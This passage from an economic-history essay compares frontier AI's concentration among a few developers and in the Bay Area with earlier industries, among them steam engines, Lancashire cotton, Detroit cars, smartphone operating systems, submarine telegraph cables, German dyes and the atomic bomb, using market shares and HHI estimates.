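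These events also complicate the test for control. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) describes chips and AI as critical to American security even though private companies develop them. Those companies still decide what to train and when to offer it, but in June the government took two leading products off the world market in an evening. Control is therefore better described as "private, with a state veto" than as "private", and earlier cases may need the same intermediate category.

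### Importance that is still a forecast

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that governments are acting on a prediction. Ding and Dafoe themselves allow that AI may take decades to spread through the economy, which is plausible because earlier technologies spread slowly. The sceptic could therefore argue that it is too early to compare frontier AI with technologies that have already decided wars or transformed economies.

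The objection is weakest for cyber capability. An open-weight model has already built working attacks on the Firefox browser, and the June order uses only cyber skill to decide which models it covers. The objection is much stronger for claims about economic growth or military power in general, where most of the expected effects have yet to appear. If rivals are denied cyber skills, that may also not last long, since open-weight models have been catching up within months.

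The fairest rule is to judge every technology by what governments believed and did at the time. Otherwise the precedents will include only technologies that turned out to matter. In the late 1980s, American electronics companies asked Congress to support high-definition television, arguing that the country's chip industry and defence depended on it. Televisions became cheap imports, and the United States went on to lead the world in computing without making many televisions.

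## Earlier industries led by a few firms or one city

Detroit carmaking is the closest industrial match for frontier AI. From about 1930 until well into the 1950s, three companies headquartered in or near the city made more than half of the world's motor vehicles. Two earlier industries fit only part of that pattern. One firm near Birmingham controlled the best steam engine of the late eighteenth century, but most buyers chose an older design. Thousands of small firms in Lancashire led the world's cotton trade. Smartphone software is more concentrated than carmaking was, as two companies in one Californian county now supply the operating systems of almost all smartphones. These industries were important mainly for commercial reasons, so they are a better test of the premises about firms and place than of the premise about strategic technology.

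### Boulton and Watt, 1775–1800

The steam engine that Thomas Newcomen developed in the early 1710s pumped water out of mines reliably but wasted fuel, because it condensed steam by spraying cold water into the hot cylinder, which then had to heat up again for the next stroke. James Watt designed an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. He patented the idea in 1769 and went into business with Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and until then nobody else in Britain could legally build an engine with a separate condenser.

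Most customers bought a Newcomen engine anyway. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) counts 479 Watt engines and 616 Newcomen engines built in Britain between 1775 and 1800, the years of Watt's patent, which gives Boulton and Watt 44% of the two types. The historian Jennifer Tann, working from the firm's own papers, counted only 449 Watt engines, which would lower the share to 42%. The paper's list for the whole century also includes about 645 engines not classified as either type, presumably because their design was different or is unknown. If all of those dated from the patent years, the firm's share would be 28%. Its share of total horsepower might be different.

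Watt's engine was most popular where coal was expensive. London had 77 Watt engines by 1800 and had installed only 44 Newcomen engines in the whole century. In Northumberland, where coal was mined locally, the figures were 20 and 163. Only customers who needed the most efficient engine were limited to one supplier. AI buyers differ in a similar way, since a year-old model is good enough for some and useless to others.

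Boulton and Watt's business was concentrated near Birmingham, but the manufacturing was not. Until the mid-1790s the firm mainly sold drawings, a few precision parts and the right to build an engine, often for a third of the value of the coal the engine saved. Customers bought the heavy parts elsewhere. Until the early 1780s only four British ironworks could cast the cylinders: two in Shropshire, one in north Wales and one in Scotland. Frontier AI developers divide the work similarly, with design in one region and heavy equipment in others.

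The monopoly ended in 1800, on a date known in advance. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* describes engine building as far more competitive after that, when makers such as Fenton, Murray and Wood sold rival models. The patent was also losing its value by then, because in the late 1790s Richard Trevithick had built compact high-pressure engines that needed no condenser.

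Boulton and Watt show that a single firm in one place can control the best version of an important technology. But their share of all engines was under half, so they fail the tests for firms and place. They pass only if the market is limited to engines with separate condensers, and then they pass by definition. Their position depended on a patent that courts enforced. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such patent, so they could lose their lead sooner.

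### Lancashire cotton before 1914

Lancashire, the county around Manchester, spun and wove cotton for much of the world in the nineteenth century. Its share of the world's cotton industry depends heavily on the measure.

| What the figure covers | Date | Britain's share of the world | Lancashire's share (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of cotton goods, by weight | 1882–84 | 82% | 65% |
| Exports of cotton goods, by weight | 1910–13 | 58% | 46% |
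| Spindles | 1850 | 69% | 46% |
| Spindles | 1913 | 39% | 31% |
| Raw cotton used in mills | 1913 | 19% | 15% |
| Cotton manufactures | 1913 | 14% | 11% |

The export figures come from Sandberg in *Textiles Since 1800*. Spindles are the rotating rods that twist fibre into yarn, and historians use them to measure a mill's capacity. The 1913 spindle count is from a German statistical table, *Die Baumwollspindeln der Welt und der Baumwollverbrauch für 1000 Spindeln*, which gives Britain 55.7 million of the world's 143.5 million. Lancashire had 66% of Britain's spindles in 1850 and 79% in 1903, according to VoxEU's *Agglomeration explains Lancashire's high wage success*. The last column applies those percentages to every measure, which assumes that a Lancashire spindle produced and exported as much as one elsewhere in Britain.

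VoxEU also puts Britain's share of the world's spindles at 58% in 1900, but the true figure was probably lower. British mills were still adding spindles between 1900 and 1913, so for Britain's share to fall from 58% to 39% over that period, the rest of the world would have had to more than double its stock.

Britain had 39% of the world's cotton spindles but used only 19% of the cotton, so each British spindle used about half as much as the world average. Lancashire specialised in fine yarn, and a pound of fine yarn can be several times as long as a pound of coarse yarn. Leunig (2001) argues in *Britannia Ruled the Waves* that a spindle's work is better measured by the length of yarn it spins, and by that standard the weight of cotton understates Lancashire's output.

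*The international textile trade in 1913* (Carreras-Marín, 2012) gives the lowest figure, with the United States first at 20% of cotton manufactures and China level with Britain. The German table lists no Chinese spindles for 1913, so the Chinese figure probably includes much hand spinning. The spindle count is the better measure for comparing modern factories, while the lower figure better reflects who made the world's cotton goods.

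Cotton manufacturing was concentrated in Lancashire only when measured by exports. Foreign buyers without their own mills depended on Lancashire. In 1913 Britain's cotton exports were worth £127.2 million, more than twice those of Germany, France and the United States combined, according to Hansard's *Cotton Manufactures Value of Exports*. But many countries also had their own mills, and the export figures leave out what those mills made for their home markets.

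Concentration among British yarn and cloth firms was close to zero. *Industrial Organization and Technological Change* (Lazonick 1983) counts more than 2,000 of them in 1930. If they had all been the same size, the industry would have scored about 5 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which runs to 10,000. The real figure was somewhat higher because firms varied in size, but the 26 that also had their own marketing departments controlled only about 7% of the spindles.

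Cotton firms were easy to start. A weaving business needed £20 to £50 of capital per worker in the late nineteenth century, and a newcomer could rent space and steam power in a shed shared with three other firms. A spinning business needed more, at £250 to £300 per worker, but mills in Oldham raised the money by selling shares to local people and taking their savings as deposits.

According to VoxEU, the cotton industry clustered in Lancashire because the county had water power and poor farmland, which left people looking for other work. Steam engines later replaced the water wheels, and by 1838 the county's main advantages were cheap coal and good access to markets. It also gradually developed the skilled workers and specialist suppliers that Alfred Marshall described. These advantages let Lancashire compete while paying wages about six times those in Japan. The county had nearly half a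 million cotton workers in the 1911 census, according to Cottontown's *Crisis in the Industry*.

Britain lost its lead in cotton cloth between the world wars, mainly because other countries learned to make cheap cloth and protected their own mills. British exports of cotton cloth fell from 7.1 billion yards in 1913 to 2.0 billion in 1937, according to Hansard (1938). Sales to India fell from 3.1 billion yards to 0.3 billion, more than half of the total decline. By the mid-1950s Britain made 5% of the world's cotton cloth.

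Historians disagree about whether having so many firms made Lancashire's decline worse. In 1913 ring frames, a newer type of spinning machine, held 87% of spindles in American mills and 19% in Britain. Lazonick blames the division of British spinning and weaving between separate firms. Ring frames wound yarn onto heavy wooden bobbins, which were expensive to send to a weaving firm and often never came back. Leunig (2000), in *New Answers to Old Questions*, replies that the older machines were better for fine yarn and for export, so it was sensible to use them. New England's large firms did both spinning and weaving, but they lost to low-wage competitors in the same decades, so a few big companies probably would not have saved Lancashire.

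Lancashire led the world cotton industry for most of a century with almost no concentration among firms. The Bay Area's position in frontier AI is therefore less novel than the small number of firms developing it. Lancashire is a poor precedent for control by a few companies, because foreign buyers could choose among hundreds of suppliers and no single supplier could cut them off.

### Detroit cars, 1910s–1950s

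Carmaking began with many firms in many places. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) uses a list of every make of car sold in the United States between 1895 and 1966. In the first six years, 69 firms entered the industry, and none was making cars in Detroit. Olds Motor Works began production there in 1901 with 425 cars. The number of American carmakers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941.

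Car output became concentrated much faster than one would guess from the number of firms. Ford and General Motors made 38% of American cars in 1911 and more than 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler made more than 80%. The Detroit area had only about a quarter of the country's carmakers in 1916, but in 1915 its firms made 13 of the 15 leading makes. Those makes accounted for well over 80% of American output.

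Klepper defines the Detroit area as reaching about 100 miles from the city, so it includes Flint, where Buick had one of its plants. An area that size around San Francisco would include Sacramento. The wide boundary matters mostly for the smaller carmakers, because the three largest companies had their head offices within about ten miles of one another.

#### World shares

These are shares of American output, so comparing them with frontier AI requires multiplying them by America's share of the world's motor vehicles, which was about 85% in 1929 according to industry statistics.

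| Year | US share of world output | Leading firms' share of US output | Leading firms' share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 85% | Ford and General Motors, over 60% | over 51% |
| 1937 | 76% | All three, over 80% | over 61% |
| 1950 | 76% | All three, over 80% | over 61% |
| 1960 | 48% | All three, about 90% | about 43% |

The calculation is rough because the world totals include trucks. It also leaves out the companies' foreign factories, such as General Motors' Opel plants in Germany and Ford's in Britain. Including them would raise the figure in every row and might keep the three companies near half of world output even in 1960.

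For at least 20 years, three firms made more than half of the world's vehicles. The three leading AI developers have at least 58% of revenue, so the two industries are about equally concentrated by the share of their top three firms. The car industry was also concentrated in Detroit, if each company's whole output is counted where it has its head office.

#### Head offices and assembly plants

Detroit's share of car production is lower if cars are counted where they were assembled. From the early 1910s, Ford sent parts by rail to branch plants around the country, because a railway wagon could carry many more cars as parts than whole. By the mid-1920s it had about 30 of these plants in the United States. General Motors did the same, and assembled Chevrolets for the West Coast in Oakland, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

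The United States made 85% of the world's vehicles in 1929 and 76% in 1950, so the Detroit area would have needed more than 59% of American output in 1929 and 66% in 1950 to make more than half of the world's vehicles. It probably assembled a smaller share than that, because so many branch plants were elsewhere. It may have come closer to those shares in engines, bodies and other parts, since Michigan supplied much of what the branch plants assembled.

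Frontier AI's largest data centres are all outside California, while Detroit had some of the world's largest car factories beside the head offices. The car industry therefore employed far more people locally than frontier AI does. Detroit's population grew from 305,000 in 1900 to more than 1.8 million in 1930.

#### Why there were few carmakers

Klepper attributes the small number of firms to the cost of research, an argument similar to the one about AI training. A way to save $10 on each car is worth $1 million a year to a company that makes 100,000 cars, but only $10,000 to one that makes 1,000. The larger company can therefore afford to spend more on research, which lowers its costs and helps it grow. Competitors soon copy each improvement, so prices fall, and eventually newcomers start too small to make a profit. Only 15 firms entered the American car industry between 1923 and 1966, compared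 with 82 in 1907 alone.

Carmakers that entered before 1905 survived to old age more often than later ones, as the model predicts. In AI, however, late entrants such as xAI and DeepSeek have come close to the frontier. Carmakers also copied one another, but a new one still had to build factories and a network of dealers, whereas an AI developer can rent computing power and sell over the internet.

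#### Why they were in Detroit

In Klepper's theory of spinoffs, employees of successful firms leave to found companies nearby. The Detroit area attracted 15% of all new carmakers but 37% of those founded by former employees of other carmakers. Of the 61 such spinoffs from Detroit-area parents, 50 stayed in the area. Most descended, directly or through other spinoffs, from a few successful early companies, including Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick.

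Other economists give the city more credit. *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry* (Cabral, Wang and Xu, 2011) fitted a model with both mechanisms to the industry's history and found that the benefits of the local economy and related industries mattered more than spinoffs, particularly by helping new firms to start. *Scaling Production*, another re-examination, criticizes Klepper's reliance on how long firms survived as his main measure. Survival is an imperfect measure of a firm's contribution to Detroit, because a company that made a few hundred cars a year for two decades contributed less than one that made a million and then failed.

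The same dispute applies to the Bay Area. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc*, sees an "uncanny resemblance" between the histories of Detroit and the Silicon Valley chip industry, which also grew through spinoffs. That makes the AI laboratories look like the latest example of an industry growing this way.

#### How Detroit's lead ended

Detroit's share of world vehicle output fell before its share of the American market did. America made about three-quarters of the world's vehicles in 1950 but less than half in 1960, because European and Japanese factories recovered from the Second World War and grew quickly. American output hardly changed over the decade, and the three companies still dominated sales at home. Japanese imports took a large share of the American market after the oil crises of the 1970s, and Japanese companies began building factories in Ohio,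 Kentucky and Tennessee in the 1980s. General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009.

American carmakers mostly kept their head offices where they were throughout, so a government that watched only their addresses would have missed the change. The equivalent for AI would be Chinese or European developers catching up while OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco.

#### How close the match is

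The American car industry took longer to become as concentrated as frontier AI. Sixteen years after cars first went on sale, the top two firms had only 38% of American output. Frontier AI had three dominant firms within four years of ChatGPT's release. The comparison depends on when the AI industry began, but the difference remains even if the starting point is 2012, when modern neural networks had their first big successes. The industry would then be 14 years old in 2026, and American carmaking had 272 firms at that age.

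Counting all 272 carmakers exaggerates the contrast with AI, because most were tiny and few could have challenged Ford. The 14 or 15 leading makes are a better equivalent to the eleven AI developers that were within a year of the frontier in August 2026. The difference between those numbers is small, and AI is more unusual for how quickly its top three developers pulled ahead.

Measured by the location of head offices, Detroit's car industry is a counterexample to the claim that no major industry has ever been so concentrated both among firms and in one place, but not to the claim about strategic technologies. Governments mostly treated cars as ordinary goods to tax or protect with tariffs. In 1929 Ford agreed to help the Soviet Union build a car factory, and the US government did not stop it. A similar agreement between OpenAI and China seems very unlikely today.

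### Smartphone operating systems

An operating system is the software that runs a phone and its apps. Apple makes iOS for its own iPhones, and Google develops Android, which other companies such as Samsung and Xiaomi install on their phones. Apple's head office is in Cupertino and Google's is in Mountain View, less than ten miles away. Both cities are in Santa Clara County, so they are in the same metropolitan area even in official statistics, which divide the Bay Area in two.

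Android and iOS ran on 95% of the smartphones sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026). The rest ran HarmonyOS, which the Chinese company Huawei makes for its own phones.

| Market | Android | iOS | HarmonyOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| China | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Outside China (estimate) | 78% | 22% | close to 0% |

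The shares of phones already in use are similar. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Installed Base Forecast by Operating Systems for 88 Countries* forecast that Android would have 81% of them in 2025 and Apple 17%. TechInsights' *Narrative* gives a total of 4.7 billion phones and forecasts that HarmonyOS would pass iOS from 2026. HarmonyOS has 5% of sales and Apple has 21%, so that can't have happened worldwide, though HarmonyOS now outsells iOS in China.

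#### Android in China

Google controls much less of Android in China than elsewhere. Anyone can copy and change Android's basic code, and Chinese phone makers do so without including Google's app store, maps or search. Counterpoint Research still counts their phones as Android, but treating them as part of Google's market would be misleading because Google cannot charge for the software or withdraw it.

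The table contains enough information to estimate how many there are. Nearly all HarmonyOS phones are in China, where they make up 22% of sales, and they make up 5% of sales worldwide. China must therefore account for about 23% of the world market (5 ÷ 22). Android phones in China are 60% of that, or about 14% of the world total. Taking them away from Google leaves:

74% − 14% = 60% for Google, and 60% + 21% = 81% for Google and Apple together

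If all Android is counted as Google's, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for phone software is 74² + 21² + 5², or about 5,900. If Chinese Android is counted separately, the HHI is between 4,100 and 4,300, depending on whether the Chinese phone makers count as several suppliers or one. Rounding in the published shares could change these figures slightly. Rough estimates for frontier AI by revenue range from about 1,850 to 4,300, so phone software is probably more concentrated even with Chinese Android counted separately.

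Android also shows that open code can have only a limited effect on competition. Outside China, nearly every maker of Android phones uses Google's version, because customers want Google's apps and the many others in its store. Open-weight AI models come with no such store, so a customer who can run one has less reason to return to the firm that made it.

#### Whether the Bay Area has done this before

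Smartphone operating systems are a precedent for the concentration of frontier AI, as measured by firms and head offices. Google and Apple, which are based in the same county, supply at least 81% of the world's smartphone operating systems. They have held more than half of the market since the early 2010s, well beyond the four years in the test for duration. By comparison, the three leading AI developers have at least 58% of revenue, and one of them, Google DeepMind, had its leadership in London until August 2026.

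The comparison is imperfect because one set of figures counts phones and the other counts money. Google has a large share of phones but does not charge most phone makers for its software, while Apple earns far more from each phone it sells. Measured by revenue, Apple's share would be higher and Google's lower, but the money would still go mainly to these two companies. As in AI, the work is less concentrated than the head offices, since both companies have engineers in many countries and other firms build the phones in Asia.

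Bay Area firms quickly took the lead in smartphone operating systems from a competitor based elsewhere. In 2007 Symbian, an operating system that the Finnish company Nokia used and later bought, ran more than 60% of the world's smartphones. Apple launched the iPhone that year, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. Both soon offered far more apps than Symbian, and as more people bought the phones, developers had more reason to write apps for them. By 2011 Nokia had given up on Symbian. Apple and Android have kept their lead for much longer than Symbian did, and so far only Huawei has taken a noticeable share from them.

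Smartphone software is therefore a precedent for most of what seemed new about frontier AI's concentration among firms and in one place. The remaining question is whether smartphone software was also strategic. In 2019 the United States placed export controls on Huawei, which cut its new phones off from Google's apps and led it to develop HarmonyOS for phones. The US government accepted a cost to Google, so smartphone software could pass the strategic test if the test is read literally, and the full claim about frontier AI would then be false.

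The American export controls on Huawei covered almost all the American technology it bought, and officials were mainly worried about its telephone network equipment. Xiaomi and other Chinese companies could still put Google's version of Android on the phones they sold abroad. The United States was trying to weaken one company, whereas in June 2026 it stopped every foreigner from using two AI models because of what the models could do.

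## Technologies that states treated as strategic

For about half a century, private companies in London made and owned most of the world's submarine telegraph cable, and in 1914 Britain used that dominance as a weapon. The cable industry meets the tests for concentration among firms, concentration in one place and strategic treatment, so the claim that no earlier strategic technology was as concentrated in both ways is false. German dyes and the atomic bomb each fail one of these tests. Production of the machines that print today's most advanced chips is more concentrated than frontier AI development, but those machines are also part of frontier AI's supply chain.

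| Technology | Leading producers' share of the world | Leading place's share | Control | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making submarine cable | One firm, about 73% | London, over 73% | Private | About 50 years |
| Owning submarine cable | Three groups, probably just over half | London, about 56% or more | Private, with state censorship | About 50 years |
| Synthetic dyes | Three firms, about 64% | Frankfurt area, at most 43% | Private | About 35 years |
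| Atomic bomb | One government, 100% | Los Alamos, all design; Oak Ridge, 63% of spending | State | Four years |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | One firm, 100% | Eindhoven area, all final assembly | Private, with a state veto | Since the 2010s |

### Submarine telegraph cables, 1866–1914

A telegraph cable carried messages as electrical pulses along a copper wire. Gutta-percha, a rubbery substance from a tropical tree, insulated the wire, and an outer layer of iron wires protected it. In 1866 the steamship *Great Eastern* laid the first transatlantic cable that lasted. During the 1870s, cables reached India, Australia and South Africa, and messages that had taken weeks now took minutes or hours.

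#### The makers

The Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company (Telcon) had its works at Greenwich in London. By the turn of the century it had made and laid 120,000 of the world's 165,000 nautical miles of submarine cable, according to Müller (2010), in *The Transatlantic Telegraphs and the Class of 1866*. That 73% share alone contributes about 5,300 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). A caption to the National Maritime Museum's *The reels of gutta percha covered conducting wire conveyed into tanks* puts the share at up to two thirds. Both figures are well above the threshold of one half.

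Most of Telcon's competitors were within a few miles of its Greenwich works. *British Submarine Cable Manufacturing Companies*, published by History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, places Siemens Brothers at Woolwich, W.T. Henley at North Woolwich and another large maker at Silvertown. R.S. Newall & Company, which armoured half of the 1857 Atlantic cable near Liverpool, made its last cable in 1870. London's share of world output must therefore have been higher than Telcon's.

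Telcon also controlled an input that other cable makers needed. It was formed in 1864 by the merger of a company that armoured cables and the Gutta Percha Company, which made the insulated wire inside them. Siemens Brothers was then buying its wire from a competitor, and for a time it lost interest in submarine cables. In the early 1870s a company called Hooper's planned an Atlantic line. Telcon, which held many shares in the existing Atlantic company, offered its South American concessions to Hooper's if Hooper's dropped the plan. Hooper's agreed, and in 1873 the cable it had made for the Atlantic was laid in waters off Brazil.

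#### The owners

Telcon's first chairman, the Manchester cotton merchant John Pender, left in 1868 to build up a group of companies that operated cables, usually called the Eastern after its largest member. By 1873 the group controlled the lines from Britain to India and South-East Asia, and by the First World War it owned two fifths of the world's cable. Müller lists twelve cable companies and trusts on Old Broad Street in London, eight of them at number 66. One of the eight, the Société du Câble Transatlantique Française, was French in name, but London financiers owned and controlled it.

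Britain's share of the world's telegraph cable is hard to state because a count by nationality would credit some London-owned cable to France or another country. Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable* gives British firms 56.2% of the total in 1908, American firms 19.5% and France 9.4%. The historian Jorma Ahvenainen puts the "British or British owned" share at about 80% until the First World War. The difference in counting may explain part of the gap. Britain's share had also been falling. In 1891 private companies owned 90% of the world's cable and were "nearly all British", according to *The Submarine Telegraphs of the World*, from History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications.

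The cable industry probably passes the test for firms, though only narrowly. The test requires three firms to own more than half of the world total. The Eastern group owned about 40%, so the next two owners needed a little over 10% between them. American companies together owned nearly twice that, and two of them, Western Union and Commercial Cable, owned the busiest Atlantic lines. The Eastern group alone contributes 40², or 1,600, to the HHI. The full index could have been as high as about 2,550 if each other country's cable had a single owner.

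Cable length overstates Britain's commercial power, because the American-owned Atlantic cables carried the most traffic. Headrick points out that it understates Britain's military power. Many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies, and the Eastern group also controlled the Danish company that ran the land lines across Russia to China and the American company that ran a cable across the Pacific.

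#### Cables in wartime

Britain first used its position in the telegraph cable network during the Anglo-Boer War of 1899–1902, when it censored foreign telegrams. France and Germany responded by trying to build their own networks. Headrick calls the effort hopeless, because cables cost too much and British ships could cut them in a war.

Britain paid for secure cable routes. It wanted them to come ashore only on British territory, forming an "All-Red Line", even where another route would have been shorter or carried more paying traffic. In 1911 a defence committee calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford. The Eastern group agreed to store spare cable and station repair ships around the Empire, the Naval Submarine League reports. Other officials were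 meanwhile planning how to isolate Germany by cutting cables, and the government approved their plan in 1912, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables*.

The order to cut Germany's undersea cables came just after midnight on 5 August 1914, a day after Britain declared war. According to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*, the cable ship *Alert* left Dover before two in the morning, dragged a hook along the seabed and within hours had severed almost all of Germany's links with the outside world. An article from the US Department of Defense names a different ship, the *Telconia*, and puts the number of cables cut at five.

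Besides silencing Germany, cutting the cables pushed other countries' messages onto lines that Britain and its allies controlled, which Dunley considers a critical advantage. The British government had placed censors in the cable companies' offices, including the Eastern's office in Hong Kong. In Britain, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day, and another 400 worked at 120 stations overseas. In 1917 Britain intercepted the Zimmermann Telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico American territory. The telegram helped bring the United States into the war.

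#### How the lead ended

Radio ended Britain's lead, which no competing cable company had managed to do. By 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of long-distance radio stations and France had 3,150, while the British Empire, which already had its cables, had only 700. Then in 1924 Guglielmo Marconi showed that short waves could cross the world from a transmitter that cost a twentieth as much as the older kind. The British Post Office charged fourpence a word to Australia by shortwave, a twelfth of the cable price. Within six months the service had taken 65% of the cable traffic to India and Australia.

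British companies' share of the cables was also falling. In 1921 they owned more than 130,000 of about 298,000 nautical miles, or 44%, according to figures in *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*. Britain nevertheless considered cables strategic enough to keep even barely used ones open after 1928, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year, because anyone could listen to a radio message.

#### Whether cables defeat the claim

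If concentration is measured by manufacturing, the cable industry is a counterexample to the four-premise claim. One private firm made about three quarters of the world's cable, nearly all of its serious competitors were in the same city, and states fought over the product.

For anyone interested in control, owning cables is a better comparison than making them, because cable makers arguably had little power over their customers once a cable was in the water. The first cable from Dover to Calais, laid in 1851, was still working forty years later, whereas an AI developer can withdraw a model in an evening. The claim also fails when judged by cable ownership, but by a small margin that depends on uncertain figures for two American companies.

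The version of the claim about wealth still holds. In 1891, all 26 cable companies had a combined capital of $200 million, about 3% of Britain's annual output. OpenAI and Anthropic are together valued at nearly $2 trillion, about 6% of America's annual output. The comparison is loose because the older figure is the companies' capital, not their market value, but there is no sign that the cable boom was larger.

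### German dyes before 1914

William Perkin, a student in London, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, and British firms led the new industry for its first decade or so. German firms then overtook them by hiring large numbers of university chemists. By about 1880 Germany made around half of the world's synthetic dyes, and by 1913 about 85%. Some of the remainder was made from partly processed chemicals that foreign dye makers bought from Germany.

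Three firms, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, were much larger than the rest. When the German dye makers agreed to pool their profits in 1916, each of the three received about a quarter. If profits are a fair guide to output before the war, each had roughly 21% of the world total:

0.25 × 85% ≈ 21%, and 3 × 21.25% ≈ 64%

The dye industry passes the test for firms because its top firms were about as dominant as those in frontier AI, where the top three have at least 58% of revenue. The three dye firms alone contribute about 1,350 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). But BASF, Bayer and Agfa of Berlin had been sharing profits since 1904, and counting BASF and Bayer as one supplier raises the figure to about 2,250.

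#### Several towns on two rivers

BASF was at Ludwigshafen on the Rhine, Hoechst at Höchst on the Main, just outside Frankfurt, and Bayer at Leverkusen, near Cologne. Ludwigshafen is about 45 miles from Höchst and 125 miles from Leverkusen. The three firms needed plenty of water, as well as river transport for coal-tar products and other bulky materials.

The Frankfurt area had the most firms, with Hoechst and several smaller dye makers. But all the smaller German firms together had only about a quarter of the profit pool, and at least one of them, Agfa, was elsewhere. Even if all of them had been near Frankfurt, the area would have had at most 43% of world output, and no other metropolitan area reached half.

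With a wider boundary, like the one Klepper used for Detroit, most of the world's dyes did come from one place. His Detroit area extended about 100 miles from the city, and a circle with that radius around Koblenz, midway along this stretch of the Rhine, includes all three large firms.

#### Dyes and explosives

Dye makers used much the same chemistry as explosives makers. Both started with substances from coal tar, such as phenol and toluene, and treated them with nitric acid. Phenol gives picric acid, a yellow dye that armies later packed into shells. Toluene gives TNT, which a German chemist first made in 1863 while working on dyes. A country with a large dye industry therefore had the plants, raw materials and trained chemists to produce explosives on a large scale.

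Germany needed nitric acid to make explosives, and the acid came mainly from Chilean nitrate, which the British navy could keep out of the country. BASF had opened the first factory to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air in 1913, and during the war it learned to turn that ammonia into nitric acid in bulk. Without this, Germany would probably have run short of explosives. The dye firms also supplied the chlorine for the war's first large gas attack, which the German army carried out at Ypres in April 1915.

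#### Shortages and seized patents

Britain bought more than four fifths of its dyes from Germany in 1914, and the war stopped the trade. Contemporaries often pointed out that about £2 million of dyes a year supported a textile industry with sales of £200 million. Doubling the price of dyes would have added only about 1% to the cost of the cloth, but a lack of dye could stop its sale. Early in the war, the army had trouble finding enough dye for its khaki uniforms.

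Governments responded by building industries of their own. In 1915 the British government lent money to a new company, British Dyes, and from 1921 it banned most dye imports for ten years except under licence. As a result, textile makers had to pay more for dyes that were often worse.

The United States seized the German firms' American property, including several thousand chemical patents. In 1919 it sold most of the patents for about $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, which American chemical companies had set up. The foundation licensed them to American manufacturers. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms received licences with similar fields in which they did not, and found that patenting by American inventors rose by about 20% in the licensed fields.

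Patents did not contain everything a newcomer needed to make dyes. German firms had worded many of theirs to reveal as little as possible, and yields depended on experience that nobody had written down. DuPont, the American explosives company, lost money on dyes for years and hired chemists away from Bayer to learn the missing steps. Germany had led the industry for roughly 35 years before the war. It took the war, confiscation and trade barriers to reduce its share to about half of world output by the mid-1920s.

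The German dye industry is a precedent for so few private firms controlling a strategic technology, but not for their concentration in a single metropolitan area. Calling dyes strategic also needs a qualification. Before 1914, chemists saw the industry's importance more clearly than ministers did, and governments abroad mostly treated dyes as an ordinary import until the shortage began.

### The atomic bomb, 1945–1949

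The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. Only one private firm in this history, the maker of a single type of machine, has matched that monopoly.

The work took place in three towns that the government built or took over for it, each about a thousand miles or more from the others. The American official history, *The New World* (1962), gives the project's spending to the end of 1945.

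| Site | Main work | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Elsewhere | Research, materials and administration | 237 | 13% |

Whether the atomic bomb passes the test for geographic concentration depends on whether places are credited for design, production or spending. Oak Ridge accounted for more than half of the spending. Los Alamos did nearly all of the weapon design but accounted for very little of the cost. Hanford made the plutonium for the first test and for the Nagasaki bomb. Frontier AI's designers and its most expensive equipment are also in different places. If OpenAI's whole output is credited to San Francisco, the bomb should be credited to Los Alamos by the same rule, and it would pass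 the test.

The atomic bomb fails the test for control. Private companies did much of the work, including DuPont, which built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government decided what they made, paid for it and owned the result. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this arrangement permanent by giving a federal commission ownership of all material that could be used to make bombs.

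The same law stopped the government from sharing weapon designs with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Britain started its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. In 1946 the United States had proposed handing control of atomic energy to an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were working.

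#### What the monopoly was worth

American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the plutonium design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Putting the designers in one guarded town had not kept the design secret, but even a state as large as the Soviet Union needed four years to build the factories. AI developers' leads have been much shorter, usually months, partly because followers can rent or buy the equipment they need.

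Sole possession of the atomic bomb also gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. The country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet Union, which had none, still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. A 100% share of a product does not measure how much of it exists or whether its owner is willing to use it.

Because of the atomic bomb, frontier AI cannot be called the most concentrated strategic technology in history. It could still be the most concentrated one controlled by private firms, because no firm could have sold an atomic bomb, refused to build one or moved to another city.

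### Advanced chips today

According to Akimitsu, the companies that supply the AI industry were more concentrated than the AI developers as of July 2026. Akimitsu measures this by calculating the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard measure of market concentration, for successive stages of the supply chain.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
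| Software for designing chips | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
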